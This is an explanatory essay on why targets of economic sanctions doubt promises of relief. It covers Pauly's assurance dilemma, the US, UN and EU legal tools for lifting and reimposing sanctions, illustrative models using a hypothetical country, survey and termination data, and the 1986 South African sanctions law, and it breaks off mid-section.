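# Credible assurance of sanctions relief after a target complies

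## What a promise of sanctions relief is and how sanctions legally end

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, travel or aid that one state, or a group of states, imposes on another, the target, to change its behaviour. Usually the sanctioning state first cuts off something such as oil sales or bank accounts, and says it will restore them once the target complies, for example by giving up a weapons programme or handing over a suspect. That offer is a promise of sanctions relief, and a target that does not believe it has little reason to comply. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A gunman's "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only together with the unspoken "And if you stop I won't." If the gunman means to shoot either way, his victim has no reason to stop.

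The gunman's promise not to shoot is fairly easy to believe, because a victim who stands still can see that it is being kept. Schelling called this kind of threat deterrence. He coined the word compellence for the harder kind, which is meant to make the other side do something and often requires hurting it until it does. If the gunman says "Move back a mile and I won't shoot", the victim has to give up the mile before learning whether he will demand another. Schelling thought that little except a long record of keeping one's word could make such a promise believable in advance.

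Sanctions already in force are compellence, with the further difficulty that the sanctioning state must act to keep its promise, whereas the gunman only has to refrain from shooting. Someone must sign a proclamation, pass a bill or take a name off a list, and whoever does so may not be the person who made the promise.

The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the promise inside a threat coercive assurance. He words it as "If you comply, I will not carry out my threat." If the punishment has already begun, the assurance is a promise to end it. Any conditional threat implies this assurance, even if nobody states it. One of Pauly's examples shows a threat without it. During the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, someone asked a senior official in Washington what lesson Iran should draw from the war, and the official answered, "Take a number." Iran could not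 tell from this answer whether anything it did would spare it.

Pauly distinguishes sanctions relief from rewards such as loans and trade deals, with which it is often grouped. A reward gives the target a new benefit, while relief ends a harm that the sanctioning state itself imposed. He describes assurance as "neither stick nor carrot" but the conditionality of the stick. The distinction matters in practice because a bigger reward does not reassure a target that expects punishment whatever it does. Coercive assurance also differs from the reassurance of an ally ("I will defend you"), which is a promise to do something for a friend, and from a general declaration of peaceful intent ("I mean you no harm"), as in non-aggression pacts. A coercing state can hardly make that last declaration, because it does mean harm under stated conditions and needs the target to believe so. Steps that make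 the threat more believable can make the promise less believable, a trade-off Pauly calls the assurance dilemma.

A target can concede without being certain of relief. In Pauly's account, every concession is a bet, and a target will accept a worse bet to escape a very painful punishment.

### What the target has to believe

Before making a concession in exchange for sanctions relief, a target must believe that the sanctioning state will lift the sanctions, that trade and investment will then return, and that the relief will last long enough to be worth the concession. The target may not be able to reverse the concession.

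Each part can fail by itself. *Strengthening the Economic Arsenal* (Rosenberg and Tama, 2019) found all three failures in recent American dealings with Iran and Cuba. President Obama's administration could not get Congress to repeal the main sanctions laws against either country, so it could not offer complete relief, and the two governments offered smaller concessions in return. Foreign companies then invested less than Iran and Cuba had expected, and the next administration reimposed many of the sanctions that Obama had lifted. In a 2016 review of the first six months of Iran's relief, Richard Nephew, who led the American side of the sanctions negotiations with Iran in 2013 and 2014, found that worries about the remaining sanctions had helped to stall it. Some of this is overcompliance, in which banks and firms refuse business that the law allows because they fear penalties or renewed sanctions.

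Doubts about a promise of sanctions relief compound. Suppose a target sees an 80 per cent chance that the sanctions will end, expects half the lost business to return if they do, and expects the relief to last for half the period it cares about. The promise is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or a fifth, of what full and lasting relief would be worth. In reality the three numbers are not independent. Banks that expect relief to be brief stay away from the start, so doubt about how long relief will last also reduces the business the target can expect to regain.

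### Who can lift a sanction, and who can bring it back

How long relief is likely to last depends a good deal on its legal form. *Sanctions Relaxation and Conflict Resolution* (Hudáková, Biersteker and Moret 2021), a study of eleven cases for the Carter Center, arranges the forms on a scale from goodwill gestures, through wider exemptions, removal of names from sanctions lists and suspension, to full termination, which removes the legal basis for the sanctions. The United States, the United Nations and the European Union mainly use the instruments below.

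| Instrument | Who can give relief, and by what vote | Who can restore the sanction, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Act of the US Congress | Congress, by a majority in both houses plus the president's signature, or by two thirds of both houses over a veto | Congress, by a new act; weeks at the very best |
| US presidential order | The president alone, or Congress by a joint resolution open to veto | The president alone, in a day |
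| Waiver of a US statute | The president, usually after certifying a reason to Congress | Nobody need act; the sanction returns when the waiver runs out |
| US general licence | The Treasury, with no vote | The Treasury, at any time |
| Delisting of a person or firm | The body that keeps the list: the Treasury, the EU's governments together, or a UN committee, usually by consensus | The same body; the Treasury can do it in a day |
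| UN Security Council resolution | Nine of fifteen members, with no veto from the five permanent ones | The same vote, so one permanent member can block it |
| EU decision and regulation | All 27 governments to lift early; a single refusal to renew also ends it | All 27 again; days if they agree, never if one holds out |

The president imposes most American sanctions by executive order. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict economic dealings after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026) explains. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, these emergencies lapse on their anniversaries unless the president publishes a notice of renewal in the ninety days before, but in practice presidents renew them. The reference site PolicyRisk counts about 43 emergencies in force in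 early 2026, the oldest declared over Iran on 14 November 1979.

Congress can also vote to end an emergency, but since 1985 it has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Members had submitted sixteen such resolutions by February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Only one became law, and it ended the Covid-19 emergency, which had nothing to do with sanctions. So the president alone can in effect both impose and end sanctions that rest only on an executive order. President Trump ended the emergencies over Ethiopia, Hong Kong and the West Bank, and a successor could declare them again on the first day in office.

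Sanctions written into statute are harder to tighten or lift than those imposed by executive order, and legislators sometimes choose a statute for that reason. The newest example is the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act. ComplexDiscovery's *Senate Passes Graham Sanctions Act Shifting Russia Pressure from Policy to Statute* points out that many of the banks on the bill's list were already under sanctions by executive order. For those banks, the bill mostly changed who could lift the sanctions. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) praised the bill, as it stood at the end of July, for writing the existing orders into law, requiring a written certification to Congress for any waiver, and making termination depend on Russia signing and upholding a peace agreement that Ukraine accepts, with time for Congress to review the decision.

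The Senate passed the bill by 86 to 11 on 7 August, but the president did not sign it until 18 September, six weeks later, according to Xinhua's *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill into law* (2026). Repeal would have to go through the same process, probably with less support. The Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026) notes that most of the Act ends after five years under a sunset clause, a rule that a sanction expires on a set date unless it is renewed. But the same Act extended the older Iran Sanctions Act from 2026 to 2031, which suggests that a target should take little comfort from an expiry date.

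Because repeal is so slow, Congress usually lets the president waive sanctions. A waiver is a time-limited decision not to apply a sanction that stays in law. Hudáková and colleagues report that presidents can waive congressional sanctions when the target has met the statute's criteria or when the national interest calls for it, typically with notice to Congress and renewal every six months. The terms vary by statute.

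Under the president, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs most of the financial sanctions from day to day. It can issue a specific licence to one applicant, or a general licence, which the office's *31 CFR 501.801* (2016) describes as a public permission for a whole class of transactions that sanctions otherwise forbid. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment, modification, or revocation* (1998) lets officials amend or revoke any licence "at any time", unless another law provides otherwise. They need no new finding about the target's conduct to do so.

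The same office keeps the list of people and firms whose property American companies must freeze, and it can remove names. Rosenberg and Tama report that it removed 450 in 2014, 388 in 2017 and 52 in 2018, and they see the fall as another reason for foreigners to doubt American promises. They may be right, but the same administration was in office in 2017 and 2018, and one low year is weak evidence of a policy.

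At the United Nations, a committee of Security Council members can delist people and grant exemptions, but suspending or ending sanctions normally takes a new resolution of the full Council. Termination is especially valuable to a target with a friend among the permanent members, because that member can veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. Sanctioning states have therefore looked for ways to keep reimposition possible. One is snapback, a procedure that quickly restores lifted sanctions if a party alleges serious non-compliance. Another, which Hudáková and colleagues regard as functionally equivalent, is to suspend sanctions for a fixed term, after which they resume unless the Council votes to continue the suspension. A UN vote does not lift national sanctions, so a target that satisfies the Council may still face American or European measures with their own conditions.

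The European Union imposes sanctions in two steps. Its governments unanimously adopt a decision in the Foreign Affairs Council, and a regulation then makes the economic parts binding on banks and firms. The measures come up for review every year, or every six months in the case of Russia. Like an American emergency, a European sanction lapses unless it is renewed, but renewal requires the agreement of 27 governments rather than one signature. On paper, the European rules make relief more believable than any others in the table, because a single friendly government can end a sanction by refusing to renew it and can also block its return. Hudáková and colleagues add that governments do not usually use that veto.

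Sanctioning states can have reasons other than bad faith for preferring relief that can be reversed. Schelling wrote that if compliance takes time or consists in continuing not to do something, the coercing side needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to resume the punishment. A weapons programme that stops this year, for example, can start again in three years. Hudáková and colleagues tell sanctioning states that easing sanctions need not reduce their leverage, because they can reverse any form of relief if the target goes back to its old conduct. But the target can also see that, under most of these instruments, the power to restore sanctions after cheating would let a sanctioning state restore them after a change of government or of mood.

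### One oil embargo, seen from a bank

A hypothetical case shows how the legal form affects lending. A large economy with American-style laws has passed a statute against the oil trade of a country called Marenia. The statute bars the large economy's own companies from buying Marenian oil and denies access to its currency to any foreign bank that finances the trade. Marenia shuts its missile plant, and inspectors confirm the closure. Its government then asks a bank in a third country for a ten-year, billion-dollar loan to rebuild its oil export terminal. The bank would pay out the loan in the first two years and be repaid from oil sales over the remaining eight.

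Suppose first that relief comes as a general licence. The loan is legal on the day the bank signs it, but officials can withdraw the licence the following week. In one American programme, the rules of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (2010) provided that revoking a licence does not affect acts done before the revocation. A rule like that would protect the bank from punishment for money it had already lent. But each repayment is a new transaction that needs its own permission, and without that permission the bank would lose money.

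A waiver looks better because it comes from the president and has a date on it, but if each one lasts six months, a ten-year loan needs nineteen renewals after the first grant. If each renewal has a 95 per cent chance, the chance of all nineteen is about 38 per cent; at 99 per cent, it is about 83 per cent. These figures assume that the renewals are independent, which they aren't. Most would be routine, and the risk would be concentrated around the two or three presidential elections that fall within ten years. A bank cannot remove that risk through research, because nobody knows who will be in office in year seven.

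With termination, the legislature repeals the embargo. The bank no longer has a renewal date to watch, and the old law can return only through a new bill, which the bank would see coming. This is by far the best of the three, but repeal removes only one legal basis for sanctions and leaves the president's emergency powers intact. A hostile president could declare an emergency over Marenia and ban the same trade by order that same day. Preventing this would take a further law limiting the president's power to do so. The bank also has to check who is borrowing. If Marenia's state oil company is still on a sanctions list for an unrelated reason, repealing the oil embargo does not make the loan legal, and the company must also be delisted.

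Under a licence or a waiver, the bank would probably refuse to finance the terminal and offer shorter-term credit instead, perhaps ninety days against a cargo already at sea. Marenia would sell more oil than before but still have no one to finance the port.

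## Why stronger threats can make promises of relief less believable

Before any bank considers a loan, Marenia's government has to decide whether to shut the missile plant. Let V be the value to the government of keeping the plant, and let S be the harm it suffers under the oil embargo, measured on the same scale. If Marenia keeps the plant, it faces the embargo with probability q, which is less than one if the sanctioning state may be bluffing or may tire of the policy. If it shuts the plant, it gets relief with probability r and otherwise stays under the embargo.

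Defiance is then worth V − qS. Compliance is worth −(1 − r)S, because the plant is gone and the risk of sanctions remains. Rearranging, Marenia does better to comply when

(q + r − 1) × S > V

The bracket, q − (1 − r), is the chance of sanctions after defiance minus the chance after compliance, so it measures how much Marenia can lower its risk of sanctions by complying. If the difference is zero or negative, no sanction is harsh enough to make Marenia comply. If q = 0.6 and r = 0.3, the bracket is −0.1, and a more painful embargo only makes compliance less attractive. Pauly illustrates the extreme case with the fool in *King Lear*, who is whipped for telling the truth, for lying and sometimes for keeping quiet, and so says what he likes.

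Suppose the embargo is already in force and everyone expects it to last as long as the plant does. Then q = 1, and Marenia complies if r × S exceeds V. If V = 40, S = 100 and r = 0.5, the expected relief is worth 50, so Marenia shuts the plant. If the sanctioning state then doubles S to 200 in a way that cuts r to 0.15, the expected relief is worth 30, and Marenia keeps the plant.

These invented numbers show only that harsher sanctions can backfire. Doubling S also halves the r that Marenia needs to comply, from 0.4 to 0.2, so the harsher embargo would still have worked if r had fallen only to 0.3. Extra pressure weakens the case for complying only if r × S falls, so when S doubles, r must fall by more than half. Once q is close to one, a sanctioning state has nothing more to gain by proving its resolve, and the only probability it can still improve is r.

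A low r also tends to erode S. Iacoviello (2025) points out in a survey of the field, *International Economic Sanctions*, that targets who think sanctions are permanent put their effort into adapting and evading. He adds that many recent measures look permanent, such as the limits on China's access to advanced chip-making technology, which hardly anyone expects to end soon, whatever China does.

### What relief is worth if it may not last

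The inequality treats relief as a single event, but its benefits arrive year by year. Say that an end to the embargo is worth s a year to Marenia, that Marenia discounts the future at a rate d, and that in any year there is a chance h that the embargo comes back for good. A benefit t years away shrinks by a factor of e^(−dt) because it is distant and by a further e^(−ht) because the relief may have ended by then. Adding up all future years gives a total value of

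s / (d + h)

The risk of reversal therefore has the same effect as extra impatience. With d at 5 per cent and no risk of reversal, relief is worth 20s. A yearly risk of 5 per cent halves that value to 10s, and a yearly risk of 25 per cent reduces it to 3.3s.

Modest risks can change the decision. If s is 5, a permanent embargo costs Marenia 100, as in the first example. Suppose Marenia is now certain to get relief when it shuts the plant. With V at 40, it should still refuse if h is above 7.5 per cent a year, or roughly one chance in four over a four-year presidential term. This sum, like the others, is illustrative and assumes that Marenia could not reopen the plant when the embargo returned. If it could, it would lose less from a broken promise, so targets have good reason to prefer concessions they can undo.

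A desperate government will care less about h. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, the same rise in h from zero to 25 per cent a year cuts the value of relief from 5s to 2.2s, a fall of a little over half rather than five sixths. Pauly similarly distinguishes between time horizons, arguing that a target worries first about whether the punishment will stop at all. It may accept a bargain while doubting that relief will last, but it has little reason to accept one if it expects no relief.

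Marenia may not be able to do much about h. Cilizoglu (2018), in *Ending Economic Coercion and the Consequences of Sanctions Removal*, found that sanctions return mainly because of domestic politics in the country that imposes them, and not always in reaction to what the target did after relief. Cilizoglu also found that firms from that country invest more in the former target only if both governments credibly assure them that sanctions will not return. A high h therefore also lowers s.

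### The assurance dilemma

In the example, r fell by assumption when S doubled. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) gives two reasons why they might move in opposite directions in practice, and Pauly's 2025 book explains them at greater length. First, a stronger state can do more harm and has less to fear if it breaks its word. Second, governments build up a threat by recruiting allies, getting a legislature to pass a law, and adding grievances until a majority supports it. Each step makes the punishment more certain or more painful, but can also take part of the decision to end it away from the government that promised relief.

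A state may keep punishing a target that has complied, though theorists had mostly assumed it would stop, since punishment also hurts the punisher. Sometimes it wants to warn others. In 1975, after Cambodia had released the forty crew members of the American ship *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger still argued for air strikes to show others the consequences of taking hostages. A state may also be negotiating only to cover its preparations for an attack, as Japan did in 1941. But Pauly is more interested in states that sincerely promise to stop punishing and yet continue, and he traces this to three causes, each with its own remedy.

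The first cause is that targets usually face several demands at once. If the same embargo punishes Marenia for both its missiles and its treatment of prisoners, shutting the plant brings no relief. Pauly calls such demands entangled, and they are common. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), a review built on a database of 1,547 cases since 1950, reports that governments very often cite several objectives when they announce sanctions. New grievances can also arise partway through a deal. In September 2023 Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its own oil revenue, which moved from South Korean banks to Qatar. Before Iran could draw on the money, Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again.

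Pauly's remedy is to attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that meeting a demand ends the punishment attached to it. This also signals good faith, because the government has to decide which demands come first and then face the groups at home whose causes it ranked lower. A government that meant to punish anyway would be unlikely to do that. South Africa in the 1980s is his main example of a target that saw no point in a nuclear concession while the same sanctions also punished apartheid.

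Sanctioning states can become entangled, just as demands can. Felbermayr and colleagues counted 17 countries in 2023 that were under sanctions from almost every other state. Sanctioning states rarely lift their measures together. *Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2019), which covers the main Western, UN and regional sanctions, found that more than 50 of 109 target countries faced several senders at once, and that all of the senders lifted their sanctions in the same year in fewer than a third of those cases. The European Union eased its measures against Zimbabwe faster than the United States did, but this made little impression there because people tended to confuse the two.

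Pauly uses the term "spoiler" for a member of the coalition that wants more than the state doing the bargaining does. Spoilers can sit in a legislature, as in 2017, when the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions over Russia's interference in the 2016 election. They can also be allies. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of the British garrison at Fort William Henry and sincerely promised it safe passage. His Native allies, who had canoed hundreds of miles with plunder as their only pay, did not accept the terms and attacked the column as it marched out.

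Suppose three parties can each keep the embargo on Marenia alive, and each would let it end with a probability of 80 per cent. If they decide independently, the probability that all three let it end, r, is only about 51 per cent. Negotiators can raise r by managing the potential spoilers, for instance by negotiating in secret, buying them off, or openly taking away their power to block relief. Pauly credits part of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to American efforts of this kind. He thinks a temporary fix may be enough, because it is easier to prevent a bargain than to undo one. That seems right for the first months of relief, but it is less reassuring about whether relief will last, h, since the spoilers can come back after an election.

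The last of the three causes is that a concession can reveal new guilt. If Marenia hands over the records of its missile plant and they mention a second plant, the sanctioning state learns that Marenia lied. It may then keep the embargo, even if it had fully intended to lift it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls a version of this the cheater's dilemma, in which coming clean can make a state look as if it has still more to hide. Pauly recommends that the sanctioning state make confession less risky by showing the target how much it already knows, as Britain and the United States did with Libya in 2003.

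Sharing intelligence has a drawback that the other two remedies do not. A target that learns exactly what the other side knows also learns what it can safely leave out. In Pauly's own account of Iraq after 1991, Saddam Hussein's government matched its admissions to what it thought inspectors had already discovered, and nobody believed it was being honest. Sharing intelligence works best when the sanctioning state knows nearly everything, or when it cares more about closing the programme than about getting a full history.

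All three remedies mainly raise r. Except for new legislation, they do little to bind a later government. Pauly counts Libya and Iran among the states that conceded and later saw the assurances broken.

### A survey experiment on power and restraint

In real disputes, powerful states usually differ from weak ones in their history, allies and demands, so it is hard to tell whether power or one of these other differences made their promises doubtful. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, used an experiment to separate the effect of power from that of past behaviour. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine themselves as policy advisers in a hypothetical crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus.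 China promised peaceful relations if the United States agreed and threatened "active measures" if it refused, which experts in the story took to mean provocations against American forces nearby.

Two details varied at random. Some respondents read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and others read that China did. All read that China had settled a similar dispute with Vietnam in 2020 by dividing a chain of islands. In one version, China had kept to the deal for five years; in the other, it had since pressed Vietnam for more. The first version gave China what the researchers call a reputation for restraint, a record of leaving others alone after they complied.

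Respondents then judged how likely China was to contest the American presence if Washington refused the demand, and how likely even if it gave in. They also chose a response on a four-step scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The table gives the estimated effects with the researchers' controls, which include party, education and age.

| Outcome | Effect of China being stronger | Effect of China having kept the earlier deal |
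|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's promise (five-point scale) | −0.21 | +0.35 |
| Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | +0.45 | −0.07, indistinguishable from zero |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.20 | −0.25 |

Military superiority made the threat more believable and the promise less believable, as the assurance dilemma predicts. The effects are not large. Past restraint had the larger effect on belief in the promise, raising it by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. In a simulation that held everything else at its average, a record of restraint made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. Military superiority reduced their willingness by about as much, but restraint did so without measurably weakening belief in the threat.

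On balance, though, respondents in the experiment were more willing to give in to a stronger China, because its power added about twice as much to the threat as it took from the promise. Cebul and colleagues suggest that this is because the median respondent thought China "as likely as not" to carry out its threat (q was about a half), which left a lot of room for q to rise. If a state's sanctions are already hurting the target, q has much less room to rise, so the loss in r could well outweigh the gain in q. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

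It is unclear how far the results apply to governments, because the respondents were members of the American public. The researchers concede that a sample of policymakers would have been better. They argue that ordinary people think less strategically on average and probably pay more attention to the immediate threat than to what might follow compliance, so officials should react to promises at least as much as the public does. The results were similar when they re-ran the analysis on the respondents who most resembled officials. Still, the respondents risked nothing by their answers, and their country is far more used to making such demands than to receiving them. The scenario also involved military harassment and the fear of further demands, rather than a target waiting for sanctions to end.

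The result on restraint is probably the most useful one for a sanctioning state. According to Cebul and colleagues, keeping old bargains may help because it suggests that the state has limited aims and gives it something to lose if it cheats the next target. Their historical example is Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and then spent years reassuring Germany's neighbours with treaties. His successors did not keep up the policy. A reputation for restraint takes time to build, and a state that expects a change of leadership cannot be sure that its next leaders will maintain it.

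### How sanctions have ended

If targets could see that sanctions reliably ended after compliance, r would be high and much of this problem would disappear. Researchers at the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA) have compiled the best record of how sanctions end. In the 2019 version of their data, Attia and Grauvogel counted 292 cases that the United States, the EU, the UN or regional organisations had begun since 1990 or had carried over from before. By 2018 about 85 per cent of them had ended, but fewer than half had ended with even some degree of compliance. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel 2023) describes a later version with 399 cases, of which a little over 73 per cent had ended. The share may be lower partly because newer cases had had little time to end. Using the project's stricter measure, GIGA's *The Termination of International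 Sanctions* reports that the target gave in completely in less than a third of cases.

A target cannot work out r from these figures. They record how sanctions ended, but r is the share of compliant targets that got relief, so calculating it would also require every case in which a target complied and the sanctions stayed. Even a count of broken promises would be misleading because, as Pauly notes, a state whose promises nobody believes rarely wins the concession, so it has few chances to break its word.

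In the 2019 figures, at least 35 per cent of all sanctions ended without even partial compliance. If Marenia took that as its own chance of outlasting the embargo, q would be 0.65, and at S = 100 and V = 40 it would shut the plant only if r were above 0.75, compared with 0.4 when q is one. This calculation is too crude, because Marenia would suffer for years while it waited (American sanctions in the data last eight years on average), but it shows why a target might hold out even against a state it trusts.

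GIGA's researchers found that targets comply more often when their economies are weak and their politics unstable. Sanctioning states give up sanctions more often when they are politically close to the target or get new leaders. In 2009, for example, the new Obama administration lifted sanctions against 44 countries within months. The previous administration had imposed them because those countries would not promise Americans immunity before the International Criminal Court.

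Elections in the sanctioning country give a target two reasons to delay complying. A new government may lift the sanctions without any concession, which lowers q, or it may cancel relief the target has already earned by complying, which raises h.

Domestic groups can also keep sanctions going. A president can strengthen a demand by tying it to voters who care strongly about it, since the target will then see that settling for little would lose the president votes. This creates an assurance dilemma within one country, because the voters who make the threat believable may later regard a reasonable offer from the target as a betrayal and oppose relief. Other groups profit from the sanctions themselves, such as producers who no longer have to compete with imports from the target. Attia and Grauvogel cite the American embargo on Cuba as one that domestic demands largely kept in place.

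How governments word their sanctions also seems to matter. In the 2023 data, sanctions with clearly stated conditions for ending were shorter, while those whose goals changed lasted longer. The United States, whose sanctions last longest on average, is also the least clear. Only 5 per cent of its decisions contained an expiry date, about 10 per cent provided for a review, and more than a third of the documents that imposed sanctions set out no clear objective. Selection may explain part of this link between clarity and duration, since governments can easily write precise conditions for simple goals, such as a return to civilian rule after a coup. But a target that does not know what would count as compliance can hardly assign a high value to r.

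### Other reasons to refuse

A target that defies sanctions may care more about the forbidden activity than about the pain of sanctions. In the inequality this is a high V, which no promise of relief can overcome. If the plant is worth 250 to Marenia and the embargo costs 200, Marenia keeps the plant even at r = 1. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that in 2022 almost all scholars expected sanctions to hurt Russia badly but not to make it leave Ukraine, and few of them needed to invoke doubts about relief to explain why. Demands that a government give up power are the clearest case, since leaders who have lost office would benefit little from relief.

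Sanctions can also be so weak (a low S) that a more convincing promise of relief would change little. In 1935 the League of Nations sanctioned Italy for invading Ethiopia but left out oil, and Italy carried on with the war. Soviet aid cushioned Cuba against US sanctions for decades.

Defiance alone is not evidence for Pauly's theory, because high stakes, weak sanctions, an unconvincing threat and an unconvincing promise all produce the same refusal. The nuclear cases he collected count somewhat against the simple argument that targets refuse because the stakes are high. States care a great deal about nuclear weapons, yet by his count 15 of 21 attempts to coerce them over nuclear programmes (71 per cent) won a concession, compared with about 35 per cent for coercion in general. The comparison makes the nuclear record look better than it is, because he counts any concession, including partial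 and temporary ones. Pauly does not offer the rate as evidence for the assurance dilemma.

Pauly's main test is timing. If threats alone were enough, targets should give way soon after a threat becomes more believable. Pauly used government archives, interviews and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings to study South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and found that concessions instead followed most closely after targets became more confident that they would escape punishment if they complied. The evidence is fairly good, though not conclusive. Leaders who never intended to comply have good reason to say that the other side's promises are worthless, so private records deserve more weight than speeches. Iran's decision to scale back its weapons work in 2003 also fits the theory less well, because Iran acted under the threat raised by the Iraq war, when nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly answers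 that the concession was only partial and that a severe enough threat can make a target accept a poor bet. This is consistent with the inequality, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

Theories of the sanctioning state's promises also tend to leave out the target's own commitment problem. Relief makes the target richer, and it can spend the money on what it promised to give up. *Ending Economic Sanctions in the Shadow of Bargaining Problems* (Cilizoglu 2023) models this situation formally. In the model, the target cannot commit to good behaviour once it is gaining from relief, and the sanctioning state cannot fully observe what the target does. The sanctioning state may then keep its sanctions even if it would rather trade. To Marenia, this looks the same as bad faith, and r is just as low.

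The model implies that sanctions should end more often when the sanctioning state can detect whether the target is complying, provided that the target finds the relief attractive. A target that has already found other buyers for its oil has no such interest in relief and will not bother to negotiate. Cilizoglu reports that the data support both points. Attia and Grauvogel found that sanctions last longer when governments invest in bodies to monitor them, but the two findings are compatible because overseeing sanctions is different from inspecting the target's plants. Governments probably also set up such bodies for their hardest cases, and the effort already spent on them may make the sanctions harder to end.

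The target's commitment problem gives the sanctioning state a fair reason to want reversible relief, but the risk to the target depends largely on what can trigger the reversal. If the embargo could return only after inspectors found a violation, an honest Marenia would face an h close to zero, and the sanctioning state would still be protected against cheating. Most forms of relief have no such limit, however, and according to Cilizoglu's earlier finding, sanctions mostly return for domestic political reasons.

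## Two American laws that set conditions for relief: South Africa and the Soviet Union

Two well-known US sanctions laws list what the target must do to get relief. The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986 punished South Africa for apartheid, its system of racial separation under white rule. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 withheld ordinary trade terms from the Soviet Union and other communist countries that stopped their citizens from leaving. South Africa got relief within weeks of meeting the last of its conditions, while Russia, which took the Soviet Union's place under the amendment, waited eighteen years after a US president found that it complied.

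### Five conditions for South Africa

In 1986, Congress passed the Anti-Apartheid Act (*Public Law 99-440*) over President Reagan's veto. It banned new American investment in South Africa, loans to its government, and imports of its coal, uranium, steel, textiles and food, among other things. Section 311 provided that these bans "shall terminate" if South Africa's government took five steps. The table lists each step, what the government did, and what the African National Congress (ANC), Nelson Mandela's movement and the main black opposition, still disputed in July 1991.

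| Condition | What South Africa did | What the ANC disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Release Mandela and everyone persecuted for their political beliefs or unduly held without trial | Freed Mandela in February 1990; announced a process for the remaining prisoners in mid-1991 | More than 800 political prisoners were still in jail |
| End the state of emergency and free its detainees | Did so by June 1991 | Nothing |
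| Unban political parties and let all races take part in politics | Unbanned them in February 1990 | Violence, which the ANC blamed on the government, made free politics impossible |
| Repeal the laws that classified people by race and assigned them to separate areas, and pass nothing similar | Did so by June 1991 | Nothing |
| Agree to negotiate in good faith, without preconditions, with true representatives of the black majority | Offered talks on a new constitution in February 1990 | Whether the government sincerely meant to hand over power |

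The list gave both governments specific conditions to discuss. When President F. W. de Klerk visited the White House in September 1990 and complained that the sanctions were still in place, President George H. W. Bush replied that South Africa had not yet fully met the first, second and fourth conditions. By Pauly's account, de Klerk had met them by the following June.

The Act also allowed some relief for incomplete compliance. If South Africa released the prisoners, met three of the other four conditions and made substantial progress towards democracy, the president could ease any of the bans after thirty days, unless Congress passed a joint resolution against it. Another clause let the president lift a ban, whatever South Africa did, if the ban made the United States more dependent on the Soviet bloc for coal or strategic minerals.

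On 10 July 1991 Bush found that South Africa had met all five conditions. In *Executive Order 12769*, Bush (1991) treated the sanctions as already ended under the Act's own terms and told government departments to carry this out. Bush (1991) told reporters that day that he "had no flexibility". He had told black members of Congress much the same two weeks earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Law May Force Him to End Curbs on S. Africa* (1991).

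The Act gave Congress thirty days to object to a partial easing of sanctions but no such period for full termination, so keeping the sanctions required a new law. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Lifts Economic Sanctions on S. Africa* (1991) reported that the Act's original supporters objected to Bush's decision but conceded they could not win a vote on such a law.

The episode is a weak test of whether clear conditions can bind a president, because Bush had opposed the sanctions and wanted to lift them. A president who wanted to keep them could have defined "political prisoner" more broadly and decided that the conditions had not been met.

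### Whether relief came too early

Mandela told Bush by telephone that the decision was premature. The argument over compliance was mostly about political prisoners. South Africa's Human Rights Commission had counted at least 850 in late June, according to Sojourners' *South Africa*. Bush answered that everyone jailed for peaceful political activity was free, and that people convicted of murder and other violent crimes did not count, even if their motives were political.

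That reading fits the Act's wording reasonably well, since the Act referred to people persecuted for their beliefs. But the critics had a fair case on the Act's requirement that South Africa release all of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Is Expected to Lift S. Africa Sanctions Soon* reported that the State Department had accepted, as part of the evidence of compliance, a newly announced process for dealing with those still held.

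Many of them wanted to keep the sanctions until black South Africans could vote. The Act named a nonracial democracy as its aim, but its conditions for relief included starting negotiations, not holding an election. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Hails Move as Big Step to Acceptance* (1991) reported that de Klerk thanked Bush for acting "in the face of pressure to shift the goal post". If Bush had waited for an election, he would in effect have added a sixth condition after South Africa had met the first five, and later targets would have had good reason to doubt that compliance would bring relief.

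Waiting would probably also have achieved less than the critics hoped. The Christian Science Monitor's *President Bush Expected to Lift Sanctions Against South Africa* noted that the European Commission had lifted its sanctions in April, and that Mandela himself admitted that sanctions were losing their effect. South Africa held its first democratic election in April 1994, so the relief did not stop the transition. Much outside pressure remained, however, so it is harder to say whether the transition would have gone as well without any.

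### The sanctions Bush could not lift

The UN arms embargo stayed in force, and so did the American policy of opposing International Monetary Fund (IMF) loans to South Africa. That policy did more damage than the loss of IMF loans alone would have, because many of the world's banks followed the IMF and refused to lend.

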